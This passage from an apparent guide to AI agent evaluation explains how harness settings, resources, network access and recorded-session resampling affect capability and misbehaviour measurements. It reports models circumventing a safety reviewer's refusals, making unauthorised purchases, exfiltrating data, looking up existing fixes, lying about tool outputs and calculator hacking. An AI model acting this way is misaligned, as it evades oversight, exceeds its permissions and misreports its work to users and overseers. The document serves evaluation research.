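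OpenAI had already found a similar effect with GPT-5.6 Sol, and its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains the likely cause. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, as it does in ChatGPT and Codex, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth of the output tokens. OpenAI gave scores only for the two changes together, so it is unclear how much each contributed. The company has an interest in blaming the harness for a low score, but ARC Prize's runs with Astra later supported the same conclusion.

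The effect also appears in cybersecurity tests. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.5 does better on its cyber ranges, which are practice networks for multi-step attacks, when the harness uses compaction to preserve relevant context. A test without compaction would underestimate what the model can do to a real network. If the maintenance agent's test harness dropped old messages instead of compacting them, a long session could lose the output of the first failing test, and the agent might repeat work or fix the wrong fault. The company would then be measuring errors that its deployed harness doesn't cause.

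### Budget

A larger token budget lets an agent try more approaches and recover from more mistakes. This helps most where the agent can easily check whether it has succeeded, as in many hacking tasks. According to OpenAI's playbook, the UK's AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens on a cyber range and improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the best result measured was not the highest possible.

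OpenAI also asks evaluators to consider the expected cost of each success. Suppose an agent breaks into a system in 5% of attempts and each attempt costs $40. Each break-in would then cost $800 on average, which many criminals could afford. Reporting only the 5% success rate would make the agent look much less dangerous.

However, more reasoning effort does not always improve results. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor and Stroebl (2025) ran agents 21,730 times with nine models on nine benchmarks, covering coding, web navigation, science and customer service, at a total cost of about $40,000. They compared models, harnesses and benchmarks separately, and found that higher reasoning effort reduced accuracy in most runs. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a test at maximum effort gives an upper bound on what the agent will do at medium effort. If the maintenance agent will run at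 medium effort with a limit of 200 tool calls, the company needs results at those settings.

### Machine resources and network access

Coding agents install libraries, compile programs and run tests, so their results depend partly on the computer they run on. Anthropic ran Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings while keeping the model, harness and tasks the same (Gian Segato, *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, 2026). In the strictest setting, each container got the resources that the benchmark recommends, and the server killed it as soon as it exceeded them. The success rate was 6 percentage points higher with no resource cap than in the strictest setting (p < 0.01).

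The success rate rose partly because fewer runs crashed. Infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% at the strict limit to 2.1% at three times the recommended resources, and to 0.5% without a cap. But up to the threefold limit, changes in the success rate were within noise, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the cap reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4. Even if every avoided crash had become a success, more than 2 points of that gain would have to come from solutions that needed the extra resources.

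One task was to fit a Bayesian network, a type of statistical model. Some AI models started by installing Python's standard data-science libraries, and under tight limits this used up the memory before they had written any of the solution. Others wrote the mathematics from scratch and needed far less memory. A memory limit can therefore favour one AI model over another without any change in their skill at statistics.

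The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where Anthropic ran 227 problems ten times each. Five times the baseline memory raised the score by 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of leaderboard differences below 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups. The effect went in the same direction for several Claude models, but Anthropic did not rigorously test other companies' models.

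Infrastructure can also affect which tasks count towards a score. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, notes that OpenAI ran only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified problems when it tested its older o3 and o4-mini models, because of infrastructure difficulties. The missing problems make up 4.6% of the set, enough to reverse a close ranking.

Network access also affects scores, because an agent that can search the internet may find the answer instead of working it out. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, audited runs on SWE-bench Pro and found that Claude Opus 4.8 had retrieved the existing fix in 63% of its successful attempts. When Cursor restricted internet access and sealed the repositories' version history, Opus's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, and the score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell from 74.7% to 54.0%. Problems with retrieved fixes had made up about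 55 points of Opus's original score, but it lost only 14, so it could apparently solve most of them without looking up the answer.

The restricted score is the better guide for the maintenance agent. The agent's shell has no network access. It can read the repository's history, but that history will not contain the fix for a newly reported bug.

### Instructions and safeguards

Instructions can have a large effect on one model and almost none on another. OpenAI's system card for Astra gives an example from tests in simulated workplace software with ambiguous requests and complicated permissions. The agent could complete every task safely, but it could also cause harm, for instance by making an unauthorised purchase. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which is a set of instructions on when the agent must stop and ask the user for approval. Users get the policy by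 default. The table shows how often each model caused a misaligned outcome.

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the policy | 19.7% | 13.5% | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| With the policy | 7.2% | 5.7% | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The policy cut Sol's rate by more than half, mainly because unauthorised transactions fell from 38.0% to 7.4%. It made little difference to Astra, probably because OpenAI had trained that model to take care with consequential actions, which left less for the policy to prevent. Two of Astra's categories rose slightly, data exfiltration (sending information where it should not go) from 4.3% to 4.5% and service disruption from zero to 0.3%. OpenAI gives no error margins for these figures, and such small increases could easily be due to chance.

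The policy also changes how the models compare. Without it, Sol's rate was 5.5 times Astra's, but with it, the rate was 2.7 times as high. Sol did slightly better than Luna without the policy and slightly worse with it. If a company writes its own system prompt, its results may not match either row, since the prompt could leave out the confirmation policy or set different rules for when to ask.

Safeguards also affect results, because the agent has to respond when one blocks an action. Codex has a safeguard called Auto-review, in which a second model checks certain commands that would run outside the sandbox. OpenAI started test sessions just after Auto-review refused a command. At maximum reasoning effort, Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, usually by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% of runs, it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the safeguard. Astra made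 no such attempts.

Suppose the maintenance agent's screening model refuses 1,000 commands a month (an invented number), and the agent tries to get around 5% of the refusals. That would produce 50 incidents a month. A test with the screening model switched off would contain none of them, because the agent would never receive a refusal. It would instead show what the agent does when its original command succeeds.

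### Replacing the whole harness

Evaluators often find that replacing the whole harness only slightly changes how many tasks an agent completes. *ShellBench* (2026), a test of everyday tasks, found this across eleven models, but the harness had a much larger effect on how they worked. In Claude Code, the models made 59% more tool calls than their own average across harnesses, and the three OpenAI models made 144% to 184% more. The models also read 61% more file text in Claude Code and used an average of 500,000 input tokens per run, compared with 192,000 in a simpler harness called Pi.

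A company that looked only at the success rate could miss these differences. Each additional tool call is another chance to delete the wrong file or read something private, so two harnesses with the same success rate may have different rates of misbehaviour. Additional calls could also push the maintenance agent over its limit of 200. If it averaged 140 calls on a difficult bug across several harnesses, a 59% increase would bring it to about 223.

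The ranking of models can also stay the same when the harness changes. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 Code on 36 AI research and development tasks. Each model ran in Claude Code, in its own developer's harness and in the open-source OpenCode, and the three models ranked in the same order in each. When only the best of three attempts at each task was counted, no model's score changed by more than 0.035 on a scale from 0 to 1. The average over the three attempts varied more, and Kimi's rose by 0.055 when it moved from Claude Code to its own harness. The harness therefore seemed to affect reliability more than the best result a model could reach. This is fairly good evidence that not every ranking depends on the harness, but it covers only three models, and Opus had only two distinct set-ups because Claude Code is its own harness.

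A model can score higher in a simpler harness. In *Act As a Real Researcher* (2026), a set of tests covering stages of scientific research, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 62.2% in Claude Code, 64.6% in Hermes Agent and 68.3% in the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. Switching from Claude Code to Hermes Agent raised Opus's score by 2.4 points and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 2.0, so in this case an evaluator could have predicted Sonnet's gain quite well from Opus's.

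The prediction would have failed badly in a study by Lasso Security, a cybersecurity firm. *Why benchmarking AI models in a vacuum* (bdtechtalks) describes how Lasso built an agent that attacked simulated business applications. Lasso ran five models in two harnesses, Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK and the open-source deepagents, with 100 attacks for each pairing. The average success rates in the two harnesses were almost identical, but Kimi K2.6 succeeded 22 times in deepagents and once in the Claude Agent SDK. The SDK uses Anthropic's message format, so Lasso had to translate requests for other companies' models. The translation cut Kimi's attacks short after an average of one turn, compared with 14.3 turns in deepagents. *AI Agent Harnesses Can Change Red Teaming Results* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 5 had nearly the same success rate in both harnesses.

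Kimi's low score in the Claude Agent SDK therefore resulted from a compatibility fault and is weak evidence of its skill as an attacker. Evaluators could find such faults by checking how many turns each run lasted before comparing success rates. Lasso also found that, on the same four tasks, Microsoft's Azure content filter blocked about 20 of GPT-5.4's attacks from deepagents and none from the Claude Agent SDK. The harnesses sent similar content but formatted their requests differently. If the company changed the maintenance agent's harness, it would need to test its filters again, even if their settings stayed the same.

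Comparisons of complete harnesses rarely show which part caused a difference. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) compares five harnesses as shipped, each with its own prompts, tools and stopping rules, because forcing them all to use the same prompts would test products that nobody installs. It fixes the sampling, reasoning and context settings outside the harnesses, which rules those out as explanations, but it cannot attribute a difference to any one design decision. That may be enough detail for a company choosing between finished products, but to repair its own harness, the company would have to change one part at a time.

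### Two builds of the same test

The test environment can matter as much as the agent's own software. In 2026, the AI safety institutes of Singapore and Korea tested how three unnamed models handled private information in routine office work, such as welcoming new employees or processing refunds. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, by Baek, Noh and colleagues, describes the 12 scenarios, half written by each institute. Both institutes ran all 12, with ten runs per model, and used the same grading criteria and grading model. But each built its own environment. Singapore mostly used imitation or local versions of the tools, while Korea used some live ones. The environments also differed in how the agents communicated with the simulated user and in the limits on run length.

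These are the results for the six scenarios that Singapore wrote. A run is fully correct if it meets every criterion for completing the task, and fully safe if it meets every applicable criterion for protecting data.

| Model | Fully correct, Singapore's build | Fully correct, Korea's build | Fully safe, Singapore's build | Fully safe, Korea's build |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
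| B | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| C | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |

Model B had the highest rate of fully correct runs in Singapore's environment and the lowest in Korea's, but it was by far the safest in both. The share of its runs that were both fully correct and fully safe fell from 58.3% in Singapore's environment to 35.0% in Korea's, almost entirely because it completed fewer tasks correctly. The choice of environment would therefore have changed which model a company picked for capability, but not which it picked for safety.

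The drop is 14 of Model B's 60 runs. Runs of the same scenario tend to go wrong in the same way, so two scenarios could account for it. The institutes also changed several parts of the environment at once, so the results don't show which change caused the drop.

Some of the difference between Singapore's and Korea's results comes from how they counted runs that hit a length limit. On the six scenarios that Korea wrote, Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs because they had hit its length limit, while Korea excluded none. The published rates of fully correct and safe runs for Model B are 36.4% in Singapore's environment and 31.7% in Korea's. If the excluded runs count as failures, Singapore's figure falls to 33.3%. With the same adjustment, Model A scores 20.0% in both environments, and Model C scores 16.7% and 18.3%. The two environments then differ by less than 2 percentage points for every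 model.

### Why a constant correction fails

Evaluators can test a proxy and adjust its score for the difference in configuration only if the deployed harness helps every model by the same amount. If the harness usually adds 12 points, for example, adding 12 points to a benchmark result will give the wrong score for a model that gains more or less than that.

Suppose the company tests its old and new models on maintenance tasks, once in a plain benchmark harness and once in its own harness. The completion rates in this example are invented.

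| | Plain harness | Company's harness | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 62% | 74% | +12 |
| New model | 70% | 68% | −2 |

The new model scores 8 points higher than the old one in the plain harness but 6 points lower in the company's. This could be because the company spent a year writing instructions to prevent the old model's typical mistakes, which the new model doesn't make. The new model may also work best when it can refer back to its earlier reasoning, which the company's harness discards.

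Now suppose the company had skipped the last test and estimated its result from the other three. It would have added the old model's gain of 12 points to the new model's 70% and predicted 82%. The true score is 68%, so the estimate is 14 points too high. In general, for an old model *M* and a new model *M′* in a plain harness *H*₁ and a deployed harness *H*₂:

$$B(M', H_2) = B(M', H_1) + \big[B(M, H_2) - B(M, H_1)\big] + I$$

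The interaction *I* is the difference between the two models' gains, here −2 − 12 = −14. A constant correction assumes that *I* is zero. To measure *I*, the company has to run the new model in the deployed harness, which already gives the score that the correction was meant to estimate.

The average effects barely show this. In the invented table, the two models' averages differ by only 1 point and the two harnesses' averages by 5. If the company splits the variance in the four scores using the formula from Zhang and colleagues, the model accounts for 0.25 of the total of 18.75, the harness for 6.25, and the interaction between model and harness for 12.25, or nearly two-thirds.

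The effect of OpenAI's confirmation policy on Sol did not predict its effect on Astra, whether calculated as a difference or a ratio. The policy lowered Sol's rate of misaligned outcomes by 10.8 points, to about 43% of its earlier value. Subtracting 10.8 points from Astra's 3.4% would give an impossible negative rate. Applying the ratio instead predicts 1.4%, less than half of the 3.0% that OpenAI measured. A fixed correction for the harness fails even within a single model, because the gap between harnesses for Astra on ARC-AGI-3 ranges from 36 to 80 points depending on the reasoning effort.

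A small test of the real candidate can catch a large prediction error. With 100 independent tasks, the new model's score of 68% would have a standard error of about 4.7 points, so the company would have good reason to reject its prediction of 82%. But to have an 80% chance of detecting a real 6-point advantage for the old model at the usual 5% significance level, the company would need around 900 tasks for each model. It could probably use fewer if both models attempted the same tasks, since some of the variation comes from task difficulty.

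### The case for standard harnesses

A standard harness is still the right choice for many comparisons, because it prevents evaluators from crediting a model with an improvement that came from the harness. When Astra came out, many people compared its 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and that TNW had itself printed the comparison. Astra scored 62.7% in the Standard harness, which reduces its lead over Sol from 92 points to 55.

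Evaluators may also want to test what a model can do with a minimal harness. ARC Prize believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve its games while deciding for itself which notes to keep. For that purpose, a harness that manages the model's memory does part of the model's task for it.

Standard harnesses are also more practical. A developer that sells a model through an API can't test it in every customer's software, and OpenAI considers it impractical to build the best possible harness for every model and task. Leading products such as Claude Code may show more of what a model can do, but Epoch AI warns that using them makes results harder to reproduce. Their makers can change them at any time, whereas an evaluator can reuse the same version of an open-source harness on next year's models.

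The main weakness of giving every model the same harness is that it disadvantages some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning available, so a harness that discards it may hurt them more than a model trained to keep written notes. Running every model in several harnesses reduces the problem. *Harness-Bench* (2026) pairs seven harnesses with ten models on 274 general tasks, and with seven of those models on another 26 tasks that involve images or other media. It runs each of the resulting 20,454 combinations only once. An average over hundreds of tasks can still be informative, but a single run is weak evidence of how reliably a particular pairing handles any one task.

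ARC Prize now reports results from both of its harnesses and labels them clearly. For the company with the maintenance agent, scores from a standard harness are an inexpensive way to decide which models to try. It should keep the list fairly long, because the model that comes third or fourth in a standard harness could be the best in the company's own harness.

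## Building a test from recorded sessions

The company with the maintenance agent can use its saved traces from sessions with the old model to test the new model on the company's own kind of work.

### Three uses of a recording

Suppose one trace shows the old model repairing a failed nightly build in 60 tool calls. The company can *rescore* the trace, which means applying a new grader to what the old model did. If someone later worries that the agent puts passwords in emails, a grader can search a year of traces for examples without running the agent. The company can also *re-execute* the 60 calls in a copy of the repository from that day. If a test that failed in the recording now passes, the copy differs from the original, perhaps because of a missing file or a newer library. Finally, the company can *resample*, which means cutting the trace partway through and having the new model continue.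 Only resampling tests the new model, since the old model chose every action in the other two cases.

Replay without a model is still useful for checking the test itself. *BTS-AgentBench* (Kim and Lee, 2026) turns logs from building sensors into 532 tasks in which an agent looks up readings and handles changes to the user's request. It distinguishes three kinds of replay. Selection replay reruns the program that picked the tasks and confirms that it picks the same ones. Artifact replay recomputes every expected answer from the sensor data. Trajectory rescoring applies the scorer to stored agent runs and confirms that the scores stay the same. When Kim and Lee rebuilt the benchmark from the same inputs, the files matched the released ones byte for byte. If a score changes, these checks show whether the cause is the choice of tasks, the expected answers or the scorer. None of them generates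 new model output, so passing all three is no evidence about how a new model would behave.

Rescoring can also reveal failures that don't show in an agent's final answer. Of 216 failed runs, 123 had a passing final answer. In some tasks, the agent had to find the sensor that ranked first in a given month and then check the quality of that sensor's data. All 41 passing runs checked the right sensor, while 28 of 40 failing runs checked a different one.

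But a reproducible score can still be wrong. The scorer had failed 31 of 87 stored runs. Two reviewers read all 87, and one judged that 86 met the task's full requirements, while the other left 85 undecided. Kim and Lee attribute the disagreement to the reviewers interpreting the criteria differently, which suggests that the requirements were hard for a person to check.

### From old sessions to a forecast

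Evaluators can estimate how often a new model will misbehave if they resample enough sessions. Williams and colleagues call this deployment simulation. They write *r*(*X* → *Y*) for the rate of a behaviour when model *X* continues conversations recorded with model *Y*, and use it to forecast *r*(*X*), the rate once *X* is deployed.

They begin by drawing user messages uniformly at random from recent traffic. A hand-picked set of difficult sessions may be better for finding failures, but it can't show directly how common failures are. Because they draw messages rather than whole conversations, they get a failure rate per reply. The maintenance company would probably prefer a rate per session, so it should draw sessions, including those that ended in a crash or timeout, which are easy to lose.

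Next, they use software to remove account identifiers and personal information. This is harder with agent traces, because the same names recur in files, tickets and tool responses. If the software replaces a developer's address in the bug report but not in the tracker, the agent may treat one person as two and email the wrong address. If the software replaces a password or other secret with asterisks, the agent can't leak it, so the test can't show whether the agent would have leaked the real one. Using a realistic fake avoids this problem.

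The evaluators then have to decide where to cut the recording. Williams and colleagues keep everything up to and including the chosen user message, which leaves one reply to generate. With the maintenance agent, a single bug report can lead to 200 tool calls, so the company could cut at the report or later. An early cut lets the new model make all its own decisions, but each run is long and rare situations seldom come up. A late cut, say just after a permission error, starts the new model in the situation of interest, but the old model's choices led to it.

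In the earlier invented example, 800 of 10,000 monthly sessions reach a lasting permission error, and the agent edits the permission file in one of every 40 of those. If the new model does so at the same rate, cutting the recorded sessions at the old model's 800 errors would give a good estimate of that rate. But if the new model is more careful and reaches only 400 such errors a month, there would be 10 incidents when the company had forecast 20. The company needs early cuts to measure how often the new model reaches these errors, and late cuts to measure what it does after reaching one.

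The new model continues the session from the cut in its own configuration. The company should rebuild the prompt with the new system prompt and tool definitions, because the stored text would give the new model the old model's instructions. Parts of the old configuration may still remain. For example, if the harness compacted the session before the cut, the new model will read a summary that the old system produced. Williams and colleagues generate only one turn, and in preliminary experiments they found no meaningful improvement from simulating several.

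Before counting, they run an automated audit of the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet, and add any important ones to the list. They then settle on a grader for each kind, in their case a prompt for another model, and count the cases it finds. If the grader finds *K* cases in *N* replies, they estimate the rate as (*K* + ½)/(*N* + 1), which is never zero. If the maintenance company found no password leaks in 10,000 sessions, the estimate would be about 5 leaks per 100,000 sessions.

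After release, they apply the same graders to real traffic. They check whether the list missed any important behaviour, whether each rate moved in the predicted direction, and how close the forecasts were. Using the same grader both times makes the comparison fair, but it can hide the grader's mistakes. If a grader misses half of all incidents in both counts, the forecast can look accurate even though both numbers are too low.

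### OpenAI's forecasts for ChatGPT

Williams and colleagues applied the method to about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four releases from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven covered disallowed or harmful content, such as harassment or help with violent crime. Most of the others concerned honesty, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to be working in the background.

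They compared the forecasts with two simpler methods. The first assumed that every rate would be the same as for the previous model. The second, available for only nine categories, used Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's existing test set of real prompts that had led earlier models to misbehave. For each of these categories, they fitted a line relating the logarithms of the test score and the real rate across three earlier models, then used that line to predict the rate for GPT-5.4.

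The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three changes of model, the real rate in those nine categories rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them and Challenging Prompts in 7. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were for extremism, where it predicted no change because none of the models had given an unsafe answer on the test set. Without extremism, the simulation was right in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7. The simulation had no advantage on the 14 smaller changes, where it was right 8 times and Challenging Prompts 9 times.

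A developer doesn't know in advance which changes will be large, so it may care more about how often it can trust a forecast of a large change. Going by the published rates, the simulation predicted a change of at least 1.5-fold in 12 of the 27 cases, and the real rate moved in the predicted direction in 10 of them.

Across 60 pairs of forecast and observed rates, the correlation on a logarithmic scale was 0.91. This is less impressive than it sounds because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others, so any forecast that reflects which ones are common will correlate well. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published figures is about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

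The formal comparison with the previous rates also failed to favour the simulation. Williams and colleagues scored each forecast *p* by how improbable it made the observed result of *K* cases in *N* replies:

$$L(p) = -\frac{1}{N}\big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\big]$$

A lower score is better. The simulation scored better than the previous rates in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse, so there was no evidence that it forecasts better overall (p = 0.66). The table shows some of its best and worst results, in cases per 100,000 replies.

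| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, observed | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Lying about tools means misstating or inventing what a tool returned. Its rate tripled, and the simulation came within 5% of the new value. A company that had assumed no change would have expected less than a third of the cases. But the simulation also predicted that fabricated facts would become much less common, and they became more common. The scoring method gives common behaviours a lot of weight, so this error decided the overall result. Without the fabricated-facts category, the simulation would have had a better average than the assumption of no change.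 The error still counts, but the effect of a single category shows that a test on 20 categories can't settle much.

The simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall by about 85%, but the rate more than tripled. Even so, the automated audit found the behaviour in simulated conversations in a retrospective test, so the method would have discovered it in advance when it first appeared, with GPT-5.1. Finding a new behaviour takes only a few clear examples, while forecasting its rate also requires the simulation to produce those examples at the right frequency.

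The timing of the forecasts also weakens the evidence. Williams and colleagues registered their first predictions on 6 March 2026, before the release of GPT-5.4. After the release, they made the test environment more realistic and registered new predictions on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found and corrected an error in each of the two baselines. Both errors had favoured the simulation.

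| Version of the analysis | Compared with previous rates | Compared with Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March, before release | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.64 | Better in 7 of 9, p = 0.13 |
| 20 April, after release but before seeing outcomes | Better in 12 of 20, p = 0.20 | Better in 8 of 9, p = 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | Better in 11 of 20, p = 0.66 | Better in 6 of 9, p = 0.047 |

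The forecasts made before release didn't convincingly beat either alternative. The improved forecasts did better, but a developer can't base a release decision on a test environment that it repairs after the release. Williams and colleagues also warn against treating the final result for Challenging Prompts as confirmatory, because they corrected the baseline after seeing the outcomes. They work for the company whose models they tested, and outsiders can't rerun the study on the same private conversations.

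OpenAI has continued to use the method. Before releasing GPT-5.5, it resampled the last reply in recent GPT-5.4 conversations. The GPT-5.6 system card covers OpenAI's forecasts for both ChatGPT and internal traffic. Such releases are an opportunity to test forecasts that OpenAI makes with the improved environment entirely in advance.

### Where the errors came from

Most of the forecasts were fairly close. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, but the worst errors were roughly ten times larger. Here the error between two rates *a* and *b* is the larger divided by the smaller:

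$$E(a,b) = \max\left(\frac{a}{b}, \frac{b}{a}\right)$$

A forecast of half the real rate and a forecast of twice the real rate therefore both have an error of 2.

Williams and colleagues traced the large errors by comparing the forecast *F*, from GPT-5.4 continuing GPT-5.2's conversations, with two other rates: *S*, from GPT-5.4 continuing its own conversations in the same test environment, and *P*, the rate in production, meaning real use. The error then splits into two factors:

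$$\frac{F}{P} = \underbrace{\frac{F}{S}}_{\text{prefix shift}} \times \underbrace{\frac{S}{P}}_{\text{environment fidelity}}$$

*F* and *S* differ only in whose conversations supply the prefixes, and *S* and *P* differ only in the environment. The errors from these two differences can cancel. If the old prefixes doubled the rate and the environment halved it, the forecast would be exactly right by luck.

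Prefix shift explains at most a factor of about 2.5 in the 21-fold error for calculator hacking, so the environment must have lowered the rate at least 8-fold. GPT-5.4 therefore engaged in calculator hacking in at most about 4 of 100,000 replies when it continued its own conversations in the test.

The test environment was probably the main source of the largest errors, because a fault in it affects every resampled conversation. If a behaviour depends on how the browser tool responds and the test environment gets those responses wrong, the behaviour may almost disappear from the test, and a larger sample will not fix this. The mix of conversations usually changes more gradually. People presumably used GPT-5.4 for much the same things as GPT-5.2, so most of the situations that led to misbehaviour were already in the recordings.

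Some forecast errors are consistent enough to correct. The forecasts for harassment were 55%, 52% and 58% of the real rate for three successive releases. After the first two, OpenAI could have used the pattern to raise its GPT-5.4 forecast from 36.5 to about 68, much closer to the observed 63.4. The same approach would be unreliable for sexual content, where the forecasts were 123%, 43% and 84% of the real rate.

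The company with the maintenance agent can check its test environment before release by resampling the old model on the old model's sessions. Suppose the old model edited the permission file in 20 of 10,000 real sessions but in only 8 of 10,000 resampled ones (invented numbers). Chance would rarely produce such a large gap, so the company should find out what its test environment lacks before using it on the new model. Matching rates would be reassuring but not conclusive, because the new model might use the tools in ways that expose other faults.

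More recent recordings may reduce prefix shift. The GPT-5.2 conversations in the study ended on 31 January, 40 days before the measured period for GPT-5.4 began. Misbehaviour rates changed considerably even within a single model's deployment, and the median change there was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Users may not be the only cause of these changes, since OpenAI also updated system prompts during these periods.

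### A public substitute for private logs

Outside evaluators don't have ChatGPT's logs, so Williams and colleagues also tried the method on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its creators gathered them in 2023 and 2024 by offering free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to people who agreed to publication. With 100,000 of these conversations as prefixes, the forecasts for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 had an average error of 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That accuracy is too low to choose between two models on one behaviour, but the forecasts could help an auditor decide what to examine more closely.

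*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models. The errors were within a factor of about 11 for 95% of the forecasts, which is a wide margin. However, the old WildChat conversations did reveal calculator hacking, a new fault specific to GPT-5.1, at about the same rate as in real use.

WildChat did much worse on six behaviours closely connected with agents' work, such as lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished a task. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times larger for these six than for the other categories. The size of the gap is uncertain, because this figure is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6-fold across all the misalignment categories, unless they averaged the errors differently. A gap isn't surprising, though, because about two-thirds of the WildChat conversations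 in their sample have at most two user messages, and 3% contain only a greeting.

Outside evaluators usually can't see a model's private reasoning either. When Sheahan and Carroll hid it from the grader, the average error for misalignment rose only from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, but the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled. A grader can't easily tell that an answer hides doubts if those doubts appear only in the reasoning.

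Public conversations also let researchers compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and asked GPT-5.4 to flag any misaligned behaviour. Eleven of these models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating artificial conversations that test for serious misbehaviour. The two rankings were almost the same, with a rank correlation of 0.97. Ordinary chats might therefore reveal dangerous tendencies, but Sheahan and Carroll also suggest, more cautiously, that Petri's overall score may largely reflect common faults such as poor handling of uncertainty. They acknowledge that their judge might favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge barely changed the ranking, but this doesn't rule out such a bias because o3 is also an OpenAI model.

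The company with the maintenance agent has little use for WildChat, because its own traces are more recent and include the tools, tickets and colleagues that the public conversations lack.

### What old sessions cannot contain

Even with a perfect test environment, the forecast assumes that the new model will meet the same situations as the old one. Let *D*(*h*) be the share of traffic with prefix *h*, and let *q*(*h*) be the probability that the new model *X* misbehaves after it. The real rate and the forecast are then:

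$$r(X) = \sum_h D_X(h)\,q_X(h), \qquad r(X \to Y) = \sum_h D_Y(h)\,q_X(h)$$

The recordings differ from the new model's sessions only in how often each situation occurs. A situation that will arise with the new model but never arose with the old one is missing from the recordings, and collecting more sessions from the old model won't add it.

Suppose the company also gives the new model a tool for releasing code to customers. None of the recorded sessions will include a release that fails halfway. The company could offer the tool in resampled sessions, but people assigned the work in those sessions when the agent couldn't release anything. Developers may also give a better model new kinds of work, such as security fixes they used to keep for themselves. Williams and colleagues caution that their results don't show the method is robust to a sudden change in what a model can do.

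Recordings also can't show how people will react to the new model. They contain a developer's answer to the old model's email, and if the new model sends a different question, that answer no longer fits. Stopping after one turn avoids the mismatch but leaves the reaction untested. If the new model writes more convincing explanations, for example, developers may check its changes less before approving them and miss mistakes they used to catch.

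Privacy rules and technical limits exclude other sessions. Williams and colleagues left out users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data for improving models, as well as temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise, API and Codex traffic, and conversations with attached files. The maintenance company might exclude sessions that involve customer data or unpatched security holes, which are the sessions where a leak would do the most harm.

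Researchers have long studied a related problem, *off-policy evaluation*, which means estimating how a new decision rule, or policy, would perform from data collected under an old one. Williams and colleagues cite a 2013 paper by Léon Bottou and colleagues on advertising systems as a precedent for their approach. A simple example is a website that shows each visitor one article and records whether the visitor clicks. If the old policy *μ* showed visitor *i*, with characteristics *x*, the article *a* and recorded the result *y* (1 for a click, 0 otherwise), the estimated click rate under a new policy *π* is:

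$$\hat V(\pi) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{\pi(a_i \mid x_i)}{\mu(a_i \mid x_i)}\,y_i$$

If the new policy is twice as likely as the old one to show an article to a visitor, a recorded click on it counts double. This only works if the old policy had some chance of showing each article the new one would choose. In 2011, Lihong Li and colleagues described a simpler version for news recommendations, using visits where the website had picked articles at random. They kept only the visits where the new policy would have picked the same article, and averaged the clicks. With 20 articles to choose from, this keeps about one visit in 20.

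Neither version works well for an agent's actions. The new model would almost never write the same 60 tool calls as the old one, so hardly any sessions would match. Weighting fails because the ratios multiply at each step. After 60 steps, a session's weight would be about 300 if the new model were 10% more likely than the old one to take each recorded step, and about 0.002 if it were 10% less likely. A few sessions would then determine the whole estimate.

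Resampling avoids these weights because the new model produces its own actions and a grader judges them directly. The website can't do this because there is no way to tell whether a visitor would have clicked on an article that it never showed. But resampling an agent's actions requires something to supply the tool responses that the recording lacks.

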